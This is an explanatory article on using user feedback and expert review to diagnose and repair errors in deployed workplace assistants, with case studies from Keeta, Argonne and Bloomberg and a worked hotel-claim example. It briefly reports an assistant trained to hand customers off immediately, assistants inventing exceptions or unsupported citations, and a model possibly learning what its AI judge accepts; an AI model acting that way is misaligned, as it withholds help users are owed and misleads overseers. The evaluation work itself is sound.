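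Judges' ratings gave the resulting model an Elo score of 1634, compared with 1465 for a model trained only on the choices. With that gap, judges should prefer the first model about 73% of the time. But the study used one model with 8 billion weights and 40 test prompts, and the margin of error on the gap runs from 4 to 247 points.

Other recent comparisons are further from office work. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) covers six types, including ratings, comparisons and corrections, but not for workplace assistants. Misra and colleagues compared ways of learning from the same edits, with simulated users. There appears to be no published study that tests ratings, behaviour, comparisons, corrections, edits and expert annotation on the same assistant inside an organisation. Until someone runs one, a company has to choose by what each signal can tell it:

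| Signal | What it says about the answer | Cases it covers | Main bias | Cost | Authority over the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary rating | Good or bad overall | The few that users choose to rate | Against unwelcome but correct answers | A second of the user's time | Usually none |
| Behavioural signal | Whether the user acted on it | Nearly all | Towards errors that nobody notices | Logging, and employees' privacy | Usually none |
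| Preference comparison | Which of two is better, but not whether either is right | Those the company selects | Towards polished presentation | Reading two answers | Depends on the judge |
| Correction | What was wrong, and sometimes the fix | Those where a user bothers to explain | Towards personal taste and mistaken beliefs | A sentence from the user, then a check | Usually none |
| Edit | Exactly what the user changed | Drafts that someone has to use | Unread drafts look perfect | Little beyond the normal work | Depends on the editor |
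| Expert annotation | What was wrong, and under which rule | A sample the company selects | Towards the expert's own standards | Minutes or hours of paid time | Only if the expert owns the rule |

### Finding the fault before choosing the repair

Ratings and behaviour are easy enough to collect everywhere, but they don't prove that anything went wrong, so they are best used to pick out conversations for someone to read. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), which covers customer service for the food-delivery company Keeta, doesn't treat low satisfaction, a long conversation or a request for a human as enough to confirm a fault. An apparently successful outcome can mislead too. At Argonne National Laboratory, which runs supercomputers for outside scientists, 18% of the support tickets marked complete had not been resolved. A company should therefore review some randomly chosen conversations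 as well as those its users complained about.

It can then review the most harmful errors first, such as the convincing but wrong answers that worried Maharaj and colleagues most. An expert decides whether each answer was wrong, following written instructions and getting a second opinion on disputed cases.

The next step is to find out which part of the system caused the error. Argonne's method, described in *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026), relies on checking whether the pages returned by the search contained enough information to answer the question and, if not, whether that information existed anywhere in the documents. Together with checks for broken tools and bad instructions, the results indicate what to repair.

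| What the check finds | Suitable repair |
|---|---|
| A tool or service failed | Fix the tool |
| No document contains the information | Write or correct the page |
| A document contains it, but the search missed it | Improve the search |
| The assistant's instructions caused the problem | Change the prompt |
| The model had the right page and instructions but still got it wrong | Store a rule, or fine-tune if the error keeps coming back |

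Argonne uses fixed rules to make this diagnosis and an AI model to check it. The result matched experts' verdicts in 40 of 52 cases held back from development, up from 35 before the team improved the rules. About one diagnosis in four would still send the problem to the wrong people, so someone needs to confirm each one before anything changes.

Many repairs don't involve training. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which describes a deployed system for maintaining documentation, reports that most of the gaps it found were missing content, which people fixed by adding to the knowledge base. *Help Without Being Asked* (2026) describes a support assistant that adds, refines and deletes entries in its knowledge base using customers' feedback and support analysts' replies.

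In a month-long pilot with 55 employees, Bloomberg's assistant sometimes invented links or cited pages that didn't support its claims. In *EvidenT*, Kabra, Kim and colleagues (2026) added a step that compares each quoted passage with its source before the assistant writes an answer. With the larger of two models, the share of answers citing a source that experts had chosen rose from 73% to 93%. The share linking to pages outside the search results fell from 18% to zero. The step added about two seconds to each answer.

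Keeta retrains its model only on errors that the model itself caused. An external AI model finds the first wrong decision in the conversation and works out what the assistant should have done, and another check verifies the correction. Keeta stores each error with the policy that applied at the time, so a later change in the refund rules doesn't make a correct old decision look wrong.

Results depended heavily on the training method. With a small set of repairs, imitation broke down during training. Preference training taught the model to hand customers to a human immediately, and it passed only 15.1% of simulated cases. Keeta then had the model learn from a copy of itself that was given the diagnosis and the repair, much as Kleine Buening and colleagues used a user's next message as a hint. That version passed 94.1%.

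Over five rounds of training, the new model's rate of confirmed faults fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, the model that Keeta wanted to replace. An external AI model drove both the diagnosis and the inspections, so some of this drop may come from the new model learning what the external model accepts. Customer satisfaction, which provides some independent support, was 4.6 percentage points lower than with GPT-5.4 at the start and 1.7 points higher in the latest period.

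### Testing the repair

A company needs test cases that it hasn't used to develop the repair. Bloomberg used about 500 real queries from its pilot, and OpenAI's support staff flag conversations that should become test cases. Keeta builds a new test from the current policy for each candidate model and keeps that test fixed during the evaluation. If a company kept its old test answers after raising its hotel cap, the test would mark the outdated figure as correct.

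The test also has to allow for chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. When Argonne reran an unchanged system, roughly a quarter of the responses changed. The team therefore compares each repair with a fresh run of the old version. Comparing it with the original answers would exaggerate the gain, because some answers picked out as bad would improve by chance on a second run. The team also chooses in advance which cases should improve and which should stay the same. It accepted three of 12 proposed changes to its diagnostic rules and prompts.

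A repair that helps overall can still introduce new errors. Argonne's assistant often asked users for more details when it already had enough to answer. A new prompt reduced this, but the assistant then sometimes failed to ask for details it did need. Good changes outnumbered bad ones by about four to one, and Jiang, Keceli and colleagues leave experts to decide whether that is acceptable. An AI judge's overall preference wouldn't be enough to decide this, since such judges can miss a repair when two answers also differ in style.

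After a release, ratings can show whether users notice an improvement. Positive feedback on Bloomberg's assistant rose 28% in relative terms, though Kabra and colleagues caution that changes in search, the interface or the users could have contributed.

### The hotel claim from click to release

The employee's thumbs-down on the refused £180 claim puts the conversation on a list for review. The company groups it with similar ones and finds that several employees followed the same answer with "Who do I ask?" or went straight to finance. A finance officer reads a few of these conversations and the pages the assistant retrieved, and finds that the £150 cap is correct but the answer doesn't explain how to get an exception.

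The officer then checks whether those pages contain the approval steps. If they do, and the assistant left the steps out because its prompt required short refusals, the company adds an instruction for the assistant to explain how to request an exception whenever it refuses a claim.

Finance has set aside 100 questions for testing. Sixty are about hotel claims above the cap, and 40 are about expenses that the company never pays, such as parking fines. The old version explains the approval steps in 14 of the 60 hotel answers in one run and 17 in another. The new version does so in 54, which is far more than chance would explain. But in four of the other 40 answers, it now describes a nonexistent way to get a parking fine approved.

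Finance rejects this version. The company changes the instruction so that the assistant mentions an exception only when the policy allows one, then retests the assistant on the same questions and some new ones. If the assistant no longer invents exceptions and still includes the approval steps, finance can approve the change for one department first.

Some employees will still click thumbs-down because they won't get their £180. If they object to the cap itself, the company can pass the complaint on to finance without changing the assistant again.
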